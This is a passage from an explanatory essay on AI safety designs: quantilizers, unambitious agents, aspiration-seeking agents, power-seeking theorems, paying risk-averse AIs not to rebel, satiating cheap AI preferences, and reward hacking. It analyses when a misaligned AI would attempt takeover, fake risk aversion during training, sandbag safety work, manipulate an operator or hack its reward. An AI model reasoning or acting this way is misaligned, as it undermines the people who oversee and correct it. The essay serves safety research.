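An agent that acts once can limit the increase in risk to tenfold, but most agents act repeatedly. In the example with 1,000 plans, a quantilizer that makes 100 independent choices with *q* = 0.1 has a 63% chance of causing at least one catastrophe, compared with about 10% for an agent sampling directly from the trusted distribution.

The problem is worse when choices build on each other. Suppose a harmful scheme has ten steps, and at each step a person would take the next action in it one time in ten. The person's chance of completing the scheme is one in ten billion. If that action also has the highest score at every step, it makes up the entire top tenth, so the quantilizer takes it every time and is certain to complete the scheme. The tenfold bound at each step has become a ten-billionfold bound overall. According to MIRI's announcement, Taylor concluded that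 ordinary quantilizers do badly in repeated games.

The obvious remedy is to quantilize only once, over complete plans for the whole period, so that the scheme's probability rises at most tenfold, to one in a billion. However, the agent then needs a trusted distribution over long plans, and it loses most of the benefit of choosing well at each step. *Quantilal control for finite MDPs* extends the approach to repeated choices and gives a reasonably fast algorithm, but it assumes that costs are independent, which rules out schemes like this one, where each step is harmless unless the agent takes the others.

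*Quantilization*, an online encyclopedia entry last edited in 2024, calls quantilizers more of a theoretical tool than a practical design. That description seems fair for an agent that acts over a long period. Sampling a few answers and choosing among the better ones is practical, but it controls the risk of only one choice at a time.

### An agent that cares only about the current episode

*Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence* (Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter, 2019) describes an agent that does maximise, but very little of the world affects what it maximises. The agent runs on a computer in a sealed room and prints text on a screen for a human operator, who types replies and gives it rewards between 0 and 1. The episode ends when the operator opens the door to leave.

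At the start of each episode, the agent finds the most probable model of the world given everything it has observed. It then chooses the actions that this model predicts will earn the most reward before the episode ends. In some episodes it lets a human mentor choose its actions instead, and it is more likely to do this when it expects to learn a lot from the mentor. As it learns, it defers to the mentor less often.

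The agent can't affect the outside world until the door opens, and by then it has received all the reward for the episode, so taking over the world would earn it nothing. Its goal is like the paperclip target that resets every January, pursued by an agent that cares only about the current year's target.

The safety claim depends partly on the room letting no information out while the door is closed. It also depends on the agent's beliefs. *Intelligence and Unambitiousness Using Algorithmic Information Theory* (2021) explains that the agent is unambitious if it believes that it gets no more reward once the door opens. A model might predict every reward correctly so far but wrongly imply that rewards depend on something outside the room, and an agent that trusted this model might try to influence the outside world. Cohen and colleagues therefore specify which models the agent considers and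 each one's initial weight, and they need a further assumption to conclude that the agent will probably settle on a harmless model.

The 2021 work proves only that the agent becomes unambitious in the limit, and offers informal reasons to expect good behaviour earlier. This matters because the agent could take over the world in an early episode, before it has become unambitious. The design is also impossible to run, because its makers would have to include an enormous number of models, each simulating an entire world, to be sure that the true model is among them.

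Even if it worked as intended, the operator would still be in the room, and the agent would have a reason to flatter or frighten him if doing so produced a higher reward. He would also remember what he had read after he left. The agent would have no reason to seek harmful effects outside the room, but also none to avoid them.

### Aiming for a range

Dima, Fischer and colleagues (2024), in *Non-maximizing policies that fulfill multi-criterion aspirations in expectation*, describe agents that aim for an expected result within a stated range, called an aspiration. The range can cover several quantities. In one of their examples, the agent should buy exactly ten pieces of fruit, in any mix of apples and oranges, for at most one euro each, so buying eleven would be as much of a failure as buying nine.

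The agent first uses a model of its environment to estimate which expected totals it could still achieve from each situation. It then chooses an action, works out what it must aim for afterwards, and repeats this at the next step. Suppose it wants an expected total of exactly 100 paperclips. One action would let it achieve an expected total between 120 and 140, and another would let it achieve one between 40 and 80. It can flip a coin, then take the first action and aim for 120 on heads, or take the second and aim for 80 on tails, which gives an expected total of 100.

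Agents of this kind have a reason to avoid over-verification that an ordinary satisficer lacks. If the instruction is to have between a 95% and a 99% chance of making a million paperclips, an agent that is 97% sure has succeeded, and checking until it was 99.9% sure would take it out of the range. An agent told only to reach at least 95% could also stop at 97%, but it would still meet its goal if it kept checking. An upper limit also generally rules out becoming a maximiser, because a maximiser would probably exceed it.

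But a 1% chance of 10,000 paperclips and a 99% chance of none also gives an expected total of 100, so Dima and colleagues suggest that the agent could prefer actions that keep the variation in results small. Because many actions usually meet the aspiration, the agent can also apply other criteria, such as avoiding situations from which it *could* make the future very unpredictable, whether or not it wants to, or staying close to what people normally do. Dima and colleagues recommend using such criteria only to make some actions more likely than others, since an agent that optimised for any one of them would be a maximiser again.

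The agent provably meets its aspiration if the aspiration is achievable, the model is correct, and the environment has finitely many states and never returns to an earlier one. The proof doesn't show that meeting the aspiration is harmless. Stealing ten oranges satisfies the instruction about fruit, because the price is certainly no more than one euro each. The design's safety therefore depends on the extra criteria, and on the assumption that an action chosen fairly randomly from the acceptable ones is unlikely to be harmful in some special way, which is false if most of the acceptable plans involve theft.

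### Power without maximising

A rule can also tend to favour power without maximising anything. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) extends the earlier theorem about agents that avoid shutdown. In its example from the video game Pac-Man, the player can go left and die at once, or go right and end up with either a cherry or an apple. Suppose the three outcomes are worth 10, 5 and 0 in some order. Surviving is best in four of the six possible orders, because there are two ways to survive and only one way to die.

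The result requires that changing the agent's goal can change its choice. Turner and Tadepalli call a rule "retargetable" if, roughly, whenever it makes the agent choose death, some rearrangement of the rule's settings would make the agent choose survival. They prove that such a rule favours survival in at least as many rearrangements as it favours death. If each setting has several suitable rearrangements, the imbalance is correspondingly larger. A rule that always sends the agent left, whatever its settings, isn't retargetable and shows no such tendency. It is also of little use, and Turner and Tadepalli speculate that more useful learning methods will be more retargetable, because people want systems they can direct to many tasks.

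The same counting works for a satisficer that picks at random from the outcomes worth at least 5. In two of the six orders, death is worth 0 and the satisficer always survives. In the other four, death and one of the fruits are both good enough, so it survives half the time. Death is not the more likely choice in any order. Averaged over the six orders, the satisficer survives two-thirds of the time, as often as the maximiser.

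Like the earlier theorem, this one counts possible settings without showing which are likely, so Thorstad's objection about Dreamland applies to it too. It is also less informative about rules whose designers fix some of the probabilities in advance. If people would seize power in one case out of a million, a quantilizer that starts from human behaviour with *q* = 0.1 will do so in at most one case out of 100,000 for any single choice, whatever the objective, so no rearrangement of the scores can make seizing power the more likely option. A quantilizer that starts from every available action with equal probability lacks this protection, because most of those actions may be ones that only a powerful agent could take.

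## Making each further gain worth less to the agent

A quantilizer and an agent that aims for a range are supposed to be safer because of how they choose, so their designers have to get the decision rule right. In a June 2026 paper for the research organisation Forethought, Elliott Thornley and William MacAskill started from the more pessimistic assumption that developers might fail to give an AI system the final goal they intended. To prevent a disaster in that case, they proposed making the system risk-averse in resources, so that each further unit of money, computing power or material is worth less to it than the one before. People could then afford to pay it not to rebel.

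Suppose an AI ends up wanting as many paperclips as possible. If it starts making them openly, people will modify it or shut it down, so it has little to lose by trying to take over. A wage that it could spend on paperclips would give it something to lose. But if every dollar buys the same number of paperclips and the AI values every paperclip equally, an AI with a 50% chance of taking over the universe won't accept less than half of it. Giving it half would be terrible for everyone else and would leave it well placed to seize the rest, and it probably wouldn't believe the offer anyway.

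An AI whose utility levels off would settle for far less. Instead of money, its final goal could be paperclips, knowledge or following instructions, provided that it values them in a way that makes it cautious with the resources it would spend on them.

### A utility function that ignores wealth

Thornley and MacAskill recommend aiming for the utility function

$$u(w) = 1 - e^{-\alpha w}$$

where *w* is the agent's wealth, including the present value of the payments it expects, and *α* sets how risk-averse it is. Utility is 0 for an agent with nothing and approaches 1 as wealth grows, much like the value of paperclips under the goal with a ceiling. If *α* is 0.01 per dollar, every further 69 dollars halves the remaining distance to 1. A hundred dollars is worth about 0.63, 400 about 0.98, and 1,000 about 0.99995.

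Economists call this constant absolute risk aversion, because the agent makes the same choices however rich it is. The reason is easiest to see from the agent's shortfall, the distance between its utility and 1, which is *e*<sup>−*αw*</sup>. Maximising expected utility is the same as minimising the expected shortfall. If the agent already has *k* dollars, the shortfall of every outcome becomes

$$e^{-\alpha(w+k)} = e^{-\alpha k}\, e^{-\alpha w}$$

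The same factor multiplies every outcome, so the ranking of the agent's options doesn't change.

For example, this agent prefers 40 dollars for sure to an even chance of 100 dollars or nothing, because its expected shortfall is 0.670 with the sure 40 dollars and 0.684 with the gamble. With another 1,000 dollars in the bank, both shortfalls are about 22,000 times smaller, but the sure 40 dollars still gives the smaller one. An agent that values money at its square root also prefers the sure 40 dollars when it has no other money, but prefers the gamble once it has 1,000 dollars.

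Background risk drops out in the same way. Suppose the agent also expects some uncertain income *Y* that has nothing to do with the present choice. The expected shortfall of an option *X* is then

$$E\!\left[e^{-\alpha (X+Y)}\right] = E\!\left[e^{-\alpha X}\right] E\!\left[e^{-\alpha Y}\right]$$

and the second term is the same for every option. This is convenient for training. To work out which choice to reward, trainers don't need to know how rich the AI thinks it is, what it expects to earn later, or whether it counts money that goes to its copies. Only agents of this kind and agents that are neutral about risk have this property.

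### What cooperation would cost

Suppose an AI with *α* = 0.01 thinks a rebellion has a 50% chance of success. Success would bring it an enormous fortune, with a utility of almost exactly 1, and failure would leave it with nothing. If it cooperates, people promise it *x* dollars, but it is only 51% sure that they will pay. It cooperates if

$$0.51\,(1 - e^{-0.01x}) > 0.5$$

This means that *e*<sup>−0.01*x*</sup> must be less than 0.01/0.51, or 1/51, so *x* must be more than 100 × ln 51, which is about 393.18. An offer of 394 dollars is therefore enough, however large the fortune is.

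More generally, if *p* is the probability of payment and *q* the probability of a successful rebellion, the AI cooperates for any payment above

$$\frac{1}{\alpha}\,\ln\frac{p}{p-q}$$

If the AI were 90% sure that people would pay, 82 dollars would be enough, and if it were only 50.1% sure, the price would rise to 622 dollars, which is still small compared with the value of the universe.

The price is inversely proportional to *α*. If *α* is 10,000 times smaller, the AI needs an offer of about 3.94 million dollars. This AI would hardly seem risk-averse in everyday choices, since it would be indifferent between 1,000 dollars for sure and an even chance of 2,001 dollars or nothing. But it would still turn down a 50% chance of the universe for a sum a company could pay.

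These sums are present values, so developers could spread them out as wages. If the AI discounts future payments at 10% a year, 394 dollars comes to about 10 cents a day and 3.94 million dollars to about 1,000 dollars a day. Thornley and MacAskill expect a day of superintelligent labour to be worth much more than either. They recommend paying every running copy of the AI, in case the copies don't care about each other's income. They also recommend paying far more than the minimum, in case developers have misjudged how risk-averse or trusting the AI is.

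An AI that is too risk-averse may prefer a small, nearly certain gain from theft to a larger but less certain payment for cooperating. Suppose it could steal 10 dollars with a 99% chance of success, or cooperate in return for a 51% chance of 394 dollars. With *α* = 0.01, theft has an expected utility of about 0.09 and cooperation 0.5, so the AI cooperates. With *α* = 0.1, theft is worth about 0.63 and cooperation 0.51, so it steals. The acceptable range is still wide, because a deal would be affordable at every value of *α* between the one that requires a payment of 394 dollars and the one that requires nearly 4 million.

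### An AI that expects to win

No payment will deter the AI if it thinks a rebellion is at least as likely to succeed as humans are to pay. More credible promises can raise the chance of success it would need before rebelling. An AI that was certain to receive 800 dollars would rebel only if its chance of success was above about 99.97%. But an extremely powerful AI might be that confident, and Thornley and MacAskill don't claim that their proposal would work on such an AI.

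They reply that less powerful AIs will probably come first. These systems would have to consider that an apparent chance to take over might be a test, or that someone might be watching. Developers could pay them to reveal their real goals, look for security flaws and do the research needed to make later systems safe. Risk aversion is therefore a way to gain time and help, and its value depends on how well people use both.

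One critic worried that the proposal would only delay takeover attempts until they were more likely to succeed. Another saw some value in AIs that take long shots, because a failed takeover would alarm people much more than evidence from an AI that had accepted a deal in a laboratory. Thornley answered that an attempt would have to get quite far to convince people, and would then have a serious chance of succeeding. He also suggested that anybody with access to a risk-averse AI could test it by giving it some money, telling it to donate the money to a particular charity, and seeing whether it did. The second critic still expected this evidence to be weaker, but on balance preferred risk-averse AIs to risk-neutral ones.

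### Long-run variance

Cooperation may be riskier for the AI than it looks. If the AI spends its wages on making paperclips, it will affect where some people are and whom they meet, and so which children are born and what the economy produces centuries later. These effects might raise or lower the total number of paperclips by far more than the number the AI made. An AI that controlled the world would no longer depend on these effects, which seems to give a risk-averse AI a reason to take over.

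In Thornley and MacAskill's model, the reason turns out to be a very weak one. They add independent random variation of the same kind to every outcome except a successful takeover. This multiplies the expected shortfall of those outcomes by some factor *M*, which may be enormous. If a successful takeover would produce *W* extra paperclips, the AI cooperates when

$$M\,(0.49 + 0.51\,e^{-\alpha x}) < 0.5\,M + 0.5\,e^{-\alpha W}$$

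Dividing by *M* shows that more variation can at most remove the last term, which leaves the condition that gave 394 dollars. For example, if the AI would make only 1,000 paperclips after taking over, the variation raises the necessary payment from the price of 392.95 paperclips to that of 393.18. The effect is small because an AI that rebels and fails faces the same variation, with no payment to make up for it.

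The result assumes that a failed rebellion is no more predictable than cooperation, which seems reasonable, and that payment is more likely than a successful takeover. One reader objected that a sufficiently powerful AI would see humans as an unpredictable threat to its plans. The worry is fair for such an AI, but because the second assumption would fail, since a successful takeover would be more likely than any payment.

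### Caution about catastrophes

The recommended utility function has an upper bound but no lower bound, so some of the problems with unlimited value recur for losses. An AI that wants blue paperclips and hates red ones might have a score equal to the number of blue ones minus the number of red ones. If *α* is 0.01, a score of −2,000 has a utility of about −485 million. The AI would rather have no paperclips than take a gamble that would almost certainly produce blue ones, however many, but has a one in 100 million chance of producing 2,000 red ones.

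An AI this worried about disaster might take over to prevent one. Thornley and MacAskill reply that it would care almost as much about making a catastrophe less bad. Suppose the AI faces the choice between a 50% chance of takeover and a 51% chance of payment, but now there is also a 20% chance of 2,000 red paperclips, which only a successful takeover would prevent. Rebelling leaves a 10% chance of the full catastrophe. Cooperating leaves a 9.8% chance of the full catastrophe and a 10.2% chance of one made less bad by the AI's making 394 blue paperclips. Those extra paperclips reduce the shortfall by a factor of about 51, so the 10.2% chance of the less severe catastrophe is about as bad as a 0.2% chance of the full one. Cooperating is therefore as bad as a just under 10% chance of the full catastrophe, which is slightly better than rebelling, so the AI cooperates.

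The calculation assumes that the AI would still receive its money in a catastrophe and could spend it on something it valued. The calculation would fail if, for example, the catastrophe was developers deleting the AI and everything it had made.

A similar assumption limits how far the AI would follow instructions it thought were dangerous. If it is 50% sure of receiving and spending its payment even in a catastrophe, it will obey an instruction that roughly doubles the risk of catastrophe. If it is 90% sure, it will accept about a tenfold increase. But when the initial risk is tiny, a useful instruction might multiply it by a thousand, and the AI would then need to be more than 99.9% sure. A risk-averse AI that cared only about human welfare might refuse to help with a very promising project, or even drive humanity extinct to rule out a worse fate. Thornley and MacAskill therefore advise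 companies not to combine this kind of risk aversion with a goal of maximising welfare. They think the risk aversion fits much better with a goal of following instructions within fixed limits, because an AI with that goal would usually count disobedience as the disaster to avoid.

### Whether the AI would reason its way out

Thornley and MacAskill agree that preferring a 51% chance of 394 dollars to a 50% chance of the universe seems unwise to us, but they can't see what would lead a very intelligent AI with that preference to give it up. The AI maximises expected utility, so it satisfies von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms, at least for ordinary gambles, and nobody can exploit it with a series of trades that leaves it worse off for certain.

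Some other kinds of risk aversion weaken when an agent considers many choices together. Suppose an agent must choose ten times between a sure 40 dollars and an even chance of 100 dollars. An agent that values money at its square root refuses a single gamble but prefers all ten gambles to a sure 400 dollars, since their expected utility is about 22 and the square root of 400 is 20, so it might decide to gamble every time. With the recommended function, shortfalls multiply. At *α* = 0.01, ten sure payments leave a shortfall of 0.018 and ten gambles an expected shortfall of 0.022, so the agent refuses both a single gamble and the whole set. A large group of its copies, each facing one of these choices, would also have no reason to gamble together.

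This is a good answer to the worry that the AI would find its preferences incoherent. But the AI's attitude to money also depends on what money can buy. If paperclips became a hundred times more expensive, an AI with this kind of risk aversion about paperclips would have an *α* a hundred times smaller in dollars. Its price would then be a hundred times higher, even though its final goal hadn't changed and it hadn't made any mistake.

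A finite final goal would not necessarily make an AI risk-averse in resources either. An AI that wanted only to build one 10-billion-dollar telescope might have no use for 394 dollars, or even for 3.94 million. It would gamble everything for a small chance of getting the full amount. So the proposal needs goals that the AI can achieve gradually, with the first gains counting the most.

### Whether risk-averse AIs would do useful work

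Companies often want nearly risk-neutral decisions because they can spread their risk across many bets. Thornley and MacAskill point out that hedge funds get such decisions from risk-averse traders by choosing the right bonuses. Similarly, an AI that is cautious about its own money need not be cautious about its employer's. They also deny that a rich AI would have to become lazy. Its utility function describes which gambles it prefers, not how hard it will work for another dollar. People slow down as they get richer partly because they dislike effort, which an AI may not.

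Payment could even get better work out of a misaligned AI. Such an AI might deliberately do badly on a task that made a later rebellion less likely to succeed. Suppose that doing the task well would reduce its chance of success from 50% to 49%, and that it would keep its fee if it rebelled and failed. A risk-neutral AI would want almost 2% of the universe as compensation. The AI with *α* = 0.01 needs

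$$0.49 + 0.51\,(1 - e^{-0.01x}) > 0.5$$

which holds for any fee of at least 1.99 dollars.

This works only if people can tell whether the AI has done the task well. One critic objected that paying an AI gets work exactly as good as people can measure, and that safety research is very important and very hard to judge. Thornley and MacAskill suggest audits, having a different AI criticise the work, and paying later, when people can evaluate it better. A five-year delay would raise the price from $394 to about $633 if the AI discounts at 10% a year. Delayed payment gives the AI a reason to do work that will still look good in five years, but it doesn't help if the work is so bad that nobody survives to pay.

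The same critic thought that an AI running a large part of a company could not be very averse to risk, and that an AI working for money would have no good final motivations. Thornley replied that he and MacAskill want developers to aim for good goals first and use risk aversion as a failsafe. The critic was more sympathetic to this version but still treated it as a fallback, which I think is right. Most people are risk-averse about money and many of them also care about their work, so the two can go together, but the wage matters most if they turn out not to care.

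Somebody else could also try to hire the AI, but its indifference to large sums helps guard against this. If it is 51% sure that its developers will pay it 394 dollars and no more than 50% sure that a stranger will pay it anything, it will stay with the developers even if the stranger offers the whole universe. But a stranger whose promises were more credible than the developers' could win it over with a small sum.

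### Whether training can instil it

Developers can't train an AI on real opportunities to take over the world, so they have to train it on small gambles and hope it will behave the same way when the stakes are far higher.

Thornley and MacAskill are cautiously optimistic about training AIs to be risk-averse, partly because the right answer to a gamble is easy to calculate. It is much harder to tell whether an AI that has written a million lines of code has followed its instructions. They also think risk aversion is fairly simple and may be quick to learn. In an experiment they cite, 32 examples were enough to make GPT-4o choose risk-aversely. If an AI learns to be risk-averse before it has long-term goals and understands that people are training it, it won't yet have a reason to fake risk aversion.

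One of their training methods is to offer the AI real gambles, such as a choice between a certain 4 dollars and an even chance of 10, reward the risk-averse choice, and let the AI spend what it wins. Another would add payments to ordinary reinforcement learning, chosen so that the utility of the AI's total earnings rises in proportion to its total reward. Suppose the AI starts with nothing, *α* is 0.01, and each unit of reward adds 0.1 to its utility. A total reward of 1 then earns it about 11 dollars, a total of 5 about 69 dollars, and a total of 9 about 230 dollars. An AI that learns to maximise expected reward in this setting behaves exactly like one that is risk-averse about the money. However, if a task has only two possible results, every agent that likes money will try for the better one, so the AI learns nothing about risk.

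But an AI with ambitious goals could recognise that it was being trained and make the cautious choices until it had a real chance to take over. Critics thought this problem was about as serious for risk aversion as for other safety training, and one found it implausible that the caution would carry over to high stakes in a badly misaligned AI. The caution might also carry over too broadly, producing a secretive AI that was too cautious to accept any deal.

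Thornley and MacAskill argue that training would also affect the AI's final goals. An AI that valued every paperclip equally, knew what money could buy and acted rationally would be risk-neutral about money. Training it to be risk-averse must therefore change its goal, give it false beliefs or make it irrational. The last two would hurt its performance elsewhere, so they conclude that training would most likely change its goal. Their argument leaves out an AI that only pretends to be risk-averse, since choosing cautiously during training could be a rational way to get more paperclips later.

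### Tests at higher stakes

In 2026, Kristina Zhang, Thornley and four colleagues tested whether language models that learned risk aversion on small gambles would apply it to enormous ones. They trained models only on choices with prizes of up to 100 dollars, using *α* = 0.01 to decide which answers were correct. They tested the models on prizes of up to 10 million dollars, and finally on sums like 10<sup>77</sup> dollars, with a note that such sums stood for correspondingly huge quantities of resources. Each test question offered a "cooperate" option with a better chance of a smaller prize and a "rebel" option with a worse chance of a much larger one.

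Their main model was Qwen3-8B, a fairly small model with about 8 billion parameters. The results at astronomical stakes were as follows.

| Training | Chose to cooperate |
|---|---|
| None | about 2% |
| Examples of correct answers | 70% |
| Examples of correct answers, some with exact ties | 70% |
| Pairs of better and worse answers | 52% |
| Adjusting the model's internal activity while it answers | 39% |

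The researchers found similar results with two other sizes of Qwen3 and with Gemma and Llama models. The training also partly carried over to hours of computing time, lives saved and money for a user, and it didn't make the models' general knowledge significantly worse.

A rise from 2% to 70% is large, considering how far the prizes were from anything in training. But even the best models rebelled about a third of the time, and the researchers said this was far too unreliable for a failsafe. The questions were also hypothetical and stated every probability. A model could do well by learning to solve this kind of problem, much as a student can calculate a fire insurance premium without fearing fires.

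*Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents* (Dhoot, Pandey and colleagues, September 2026) addressed part of this concern in a follow-up. The team wrote short descriptions of a risk-averse character, with statements such as "I am risk-averse, not timid", and trained models to behave as though the description were always in their prompt. The teacher was a copy of the model that did have the description in its prompt. The training used 960 open-ended situations, such as household finance and charity grants, and left out menus of gambles with stated probabilities. The team compared this method with three of the earlier ones on four newer models, two Qwen and two Gemma, with 9 to 31 billion parameters.

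On the original questions, character training did about as well as the earlier methods, which had trained models on that format. Dhoot and colleagues then changed the format, for example by hiding the decision inside a longer piece of work, replacing numbers with words like "likely", or making the model act through a software tool. On the two Qwen models, the best character-trained version chose correctly 90% and 95% of the time on average, compared with 46% to 57% for the earlier methods. When there was no menu to choose from, models trained by the earlier methods often put their whole budget into the gamble, which suggests that they had partly learned the format of the questions. But on both Gemma models the earlier methods did as well or better, and the larger character-trained Gemma was too cautious on every question close to the point of indifference.

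The 90% and 95% scores also come from the best of twelve descriptions, so they probably make character training look slightly better than a description chosen in advance would. Thornley co-wrote both studies, so the second isn't an independent replication, although it tests the earlier methods on new models. Neither study shows what a model would do with a real opportunity to seize resources.

As a side effect, character training made all four models more inclined to prefer a smaller reward now to a larger one later. An AI like this might have less interest in a long plan to take over, but it would also be harder to motivate with delayed payments. If it discounted the future at 50% a year instead of 10%, the price of work that people could evaluate only after five years would rise from about $633 to nearly $3,000.

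### Satisfying preferences that are already cheap

In *The case for satiating cheaply-satisfied AI preferences* (Redwood Research, March 2026), Alex Mallen argues that developers might not have to teach an AI to be content with little if some of the things it wants are already easy to provide. For instance, an AI might want a high score on each task, as some systems seem to. Developers could give it that score for as long as they don't catch it undermining their control. If it wants the score to change its programming, they could make the change in a copy that they never use.

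Mallen compares such preferences to hunger. Evolution gave people a strong desire for food, which isn't especially noble but is compatible with being a good person. Yet most people would lie or steal if they couldn't eat otherwise, so sensible societies make sure they can. A hungry dog may obey its trainer for a treat, but only if the trainer controls the food and can see what the dog is doing. An AI doing research that nobody can check may be able to get its reward without obeying, like an unwatched dog near an open bag of biscuits.

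To find out how much is enough, developers would offer the AI a choice on a real task. One option is a guaranteed payment, possibly with a bonus for good work. The other is a 99% chance of the cheap outcome it wants most and a 1% chance of a neutral outcome, such as no payment. Developers would adjust the guaranteed payment until the AI is indifferent. If the neutral outcome has a utility of 0 and the best cheap outcome has a utility of 1, that payment has a utility of 0.99. They would repeat this for different kinds of tasks and, during normal use, pay the AI the corresponding amount whenever it appears to cooperate.

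An AI whose preferences were all easy to satisfy would then have very little to gain by rebelling. If it was 95% sure that the developers would keep their promise, it would rebel only if it thought its chance of success was above 0.99 × 0.95, or about 94%. As with risk aversion, its choice depends on whether it trusts the payment more than its own plan. The lottery measures how the AI treats stated odds, but the AI would have to estimate its chance of success itself, and it may be much too optimistic about its abilities.

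The AI also has to tell people what it wants, or at least show them. Mallen tried a simple version of his proposal on Claude Opus 4.6, giving it a draft of the proposal and asking it about the Stamp Act. It could choose either a $50 donation to charity, plus $5 for a good answer, or a 90% chance of getting whatever cheap thing it wanted most. In one conversation it reluctantly chose the donation, while doubting that it had stable preferences. In the other it denied having preferences of this kind and chose neither option. This is only anecdotal evidence, and in the first conversation Mallen had accidentally guaranteed that the donation would be at least as good as the alternative. He was also unsure whether to take the answers at face value, because the model may have thought that admitting to such preferences would look bad.

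Redwood Research treats the effect on the AI's work as an open question. An AI that is sure of getting nearly everything it wants might stop trying after its code fails a test for the tenth time. Training it to try harder might make it dissatisfied with what used to satisfy it, just as people get used to a pay rise. But if it cut corners mainly because it wanted high scores, satisfying that desire could free it to be helpful, especially on work that nobody can grade.

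Whether satisfying some of an AI's preferences makes it safer depends on what else it wants. It may become freer to pursue its other goals, just as well-fed citizens who hate their government have more time to organise a revolt. In Mallen's simplified example, 90% of an AI's motivation is easy to satisfy and the other 10% is a desire for power. Once developers satisfy the 90%, the desire for power drives nearly all of its choices. The AI still has a strong reason not to get caught seeking power, because it would lose what developers give it, but this is also a reason to be patient and careful. Since a single insatiable preference can be enough to make an agent want everything, developers would need good evidence that the AI had no such preference, which is much harder to get than evidence that it likes high scores.

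Mallen therefore thinks the method is most promising for early systems that want to help, care too much about their scores, and cannot yet take over. For those systems, he thinks the chance of honest safety research could be worth the risk that a few use their freedom to sabotage it.

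## How pursuing a proxy departs from the goal

Paying an AI, or satisfying those of its preferences that take little to satisfy, is a precaution in case it lacks the goal its developers intended. It might lack that goal because developers have to train it on something they can measure. For example, the program that estimates the firm's paperclips from a camera image is probably reliable as long as nobody is trying to raise the estimate. But a machine that maximises the estimate might get a higher one from a photograph of paperclips than from real ones.

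### Goodhart's law

The economist Charles Goodhart observed in 1975 that a statistical regularity tends to collapse once people put pressure on it to control something. The better-known version is "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". Arbital's online encyclopedia entry *Goodhart's Curse* gives the example of IBM, which once paid its programmers by the line of code. This gave them a reason to write long programs, so line count became a worse guide to how much useful work they did.

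Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart’s Law*, distinguish four mechanisms.

- Regressional: choosing the highest score also selects for errors that raise the score. If several people bid what they think an item is worth, the winner has probably overestimated it.
- Extremal: very high scores come from unusual conditions, where the measure no longer tracks the goal. A wind gauge may read too low in winds stronger than its design allows, so its readings stop predicting damage.
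- Causal: acting on the measure breaks its connection with the goal. A teacher can raise test scores by altering them, but the pupils learn nothing.
- Adversarial: somebody with different goals exploits the measure. The British authorities in India supposedly offered a reward for dead cobras, and people bred cobras to collect it.

Every inexact measure has the regressional problem, but it is often mild. If the errors are similar for every option and unrelated to its value, the option with the highest score is still the best choice, though its value will probably be lower than its score. The problem is worse if some options are much harder to judge than others. In an example from Arbital, five actions are each worth 10 dollars and five are each worth −20 dollars. The agent's estimates are typically off by about 2 dollars for the good actions and 100 dollars for the bad ones. It will choose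 a bad action about 90% of the time, because at least one of the five unreliable estimates is usually far too high. With only one action of each kind, it would make this mistake about 38% of the time, so an agent that can consider more options needs better estimates.

### Reward hacking

In reinforcement learning, reward hacking means that optimising an imperfect proxy reward leads to poor results by the true reward. A well-known case is a boat in a racing game that went round in circles collecting bonus items and never finished the course. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, asked when a proxy rules this out. They call a proxy "hackable" if there are two policies (rules for choosing actions), π and π′, such that

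$$J_1(\pi) < J_1(\pi') \quad\text{and}\quad J_2(\pi) > J_2(\pi')$$

where *J*₁ is the expected true reward and *J*₂ the expected proxy reward. Moving from π′ to π would then raise the proxy and make things worse.

In their example, a robot cleans an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen for an owner who values each clean room at 1. Suppose the proxy gives 1 each for the attic and bedroom and nothing for the kitchen. The robot may skip the kitchen, but it never scores higher for a result the owner likes less, so the proxy is unhackable. A proxy that rewards only the attic is hackable, because cleaning the attic alone scores higher than cleaning the other two rooms, which the owner would prefer.

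This assumes that the robot simply picks which rooms to clean. If it can also act at random, even the first proxy is hackable. Cleaning the attic half the time and cleaning nothing the rest of the time has an expected proxy score of 0.5, while always cleaning the kitchen scores 0. But the owner gets an expected value of 0.5 from the first policy and 1 from the second.

Skalse and colleagues proved that nearly every proxy can be hacked, meaning that a change of policy can raise the proxy reward while lowering the true reward. If the agent can choose any policy, including random ones, a proxy is unhackable only if it ranks all policies exactly as the true reward does, or if one of the two rewards rates all policies equally. The result still holds if the agent is limited to policies that come close to the maximum reward.

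The result is more encouraging when the agent chooses from a finite list of policies. Skalse and colleagues argued that there is then always an unhackable proxy that is neither useless nor a copy of the true ranking. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) corrects this by adding the condition that the policies' visit counts, which record how often each policy leads to each situation and action, must not all lie on one line. With only two policies, for example, a proxy can rank them correctly, reverse them or tie them, and none of these gives the kind of proxy Skalse and colleagues described. The paper also extends the theory to agents that plan with an imperfect model of the world, where it finds a similar impossibility result but no guarantee for finite lists.

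These results matter for finite goals because a narrow task is a proxy for everything its owner cares about. A reward for bringing one quart of milk leaves out the other shoppers, the traffic and the owner's bank balance. Skalse and colleagues conclude that a reward for a narrow task will always be hackable when the true reward covers people's broader values.

A proxy can be hackable without the agent ever hacking it, because hackability requires only one pair of policies that the proxy ranks in the wrong order, and the agent may never come across them. Skalse and colleagues give the example of a robot learning to wash dishes. It is very unlikely to solve climate change on the way, so it hardly matters that the proxy would give it no credit for doing so. They cite experiments in which optimising a proxy led to reward hacking in five of nine settings.

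A less strict definition, from *Correlated Proxies* (2024), covers only cases where the policy that scores best on the proxy does worse on the true reward than some reference policy, such as the one people use now. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) states this definition formally and notes that it applies only to proxies that correlate with the true reward under the reference policy. By this standard, a proxy can contain many mistakes as long as maximising it still improves on the reference policy.

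### Proxies that leave something out

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) studies proxies that omit something people value. In its model, a person always prefers more of several things, but resources are limited, so having more of one eventually means having less of another. A robot maximises a proxy that includes only some of these things. If the robot's efforts settle on a final state, everything the proxy omits will be at its lowest possible level, because otherwise the robot could reduce an omitted thing slightly and use the resources to increase something in the proxy.

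How bad this is depends on what the lowest level is like. Suppose a person's value is √*x* + √*y*, where *x* and *y* can't be negative and can sum to at most 100, and the proxy is *x* alone.

| What the agent does | *x* | *y* | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Divides the resources evenly | 50 | 50 | 14.14 |
| Maximises *x* | 100 | 0 | 10 |
| Stops at *x* = 60 and leaves the rest for *y* | 60 | 40 | 14.07 |
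| Stops at *x* = 60 and spends the rest on checking | 60 | 0 | 7.75 |

Stopping at 60 loses almost nothing, and any target from 30 to 70 gives at least 13.84, about 98% of the best possible value. So designers who know very little about *y* could still choose a good target for *x*, as long as they know that *y* needs a substantial share.

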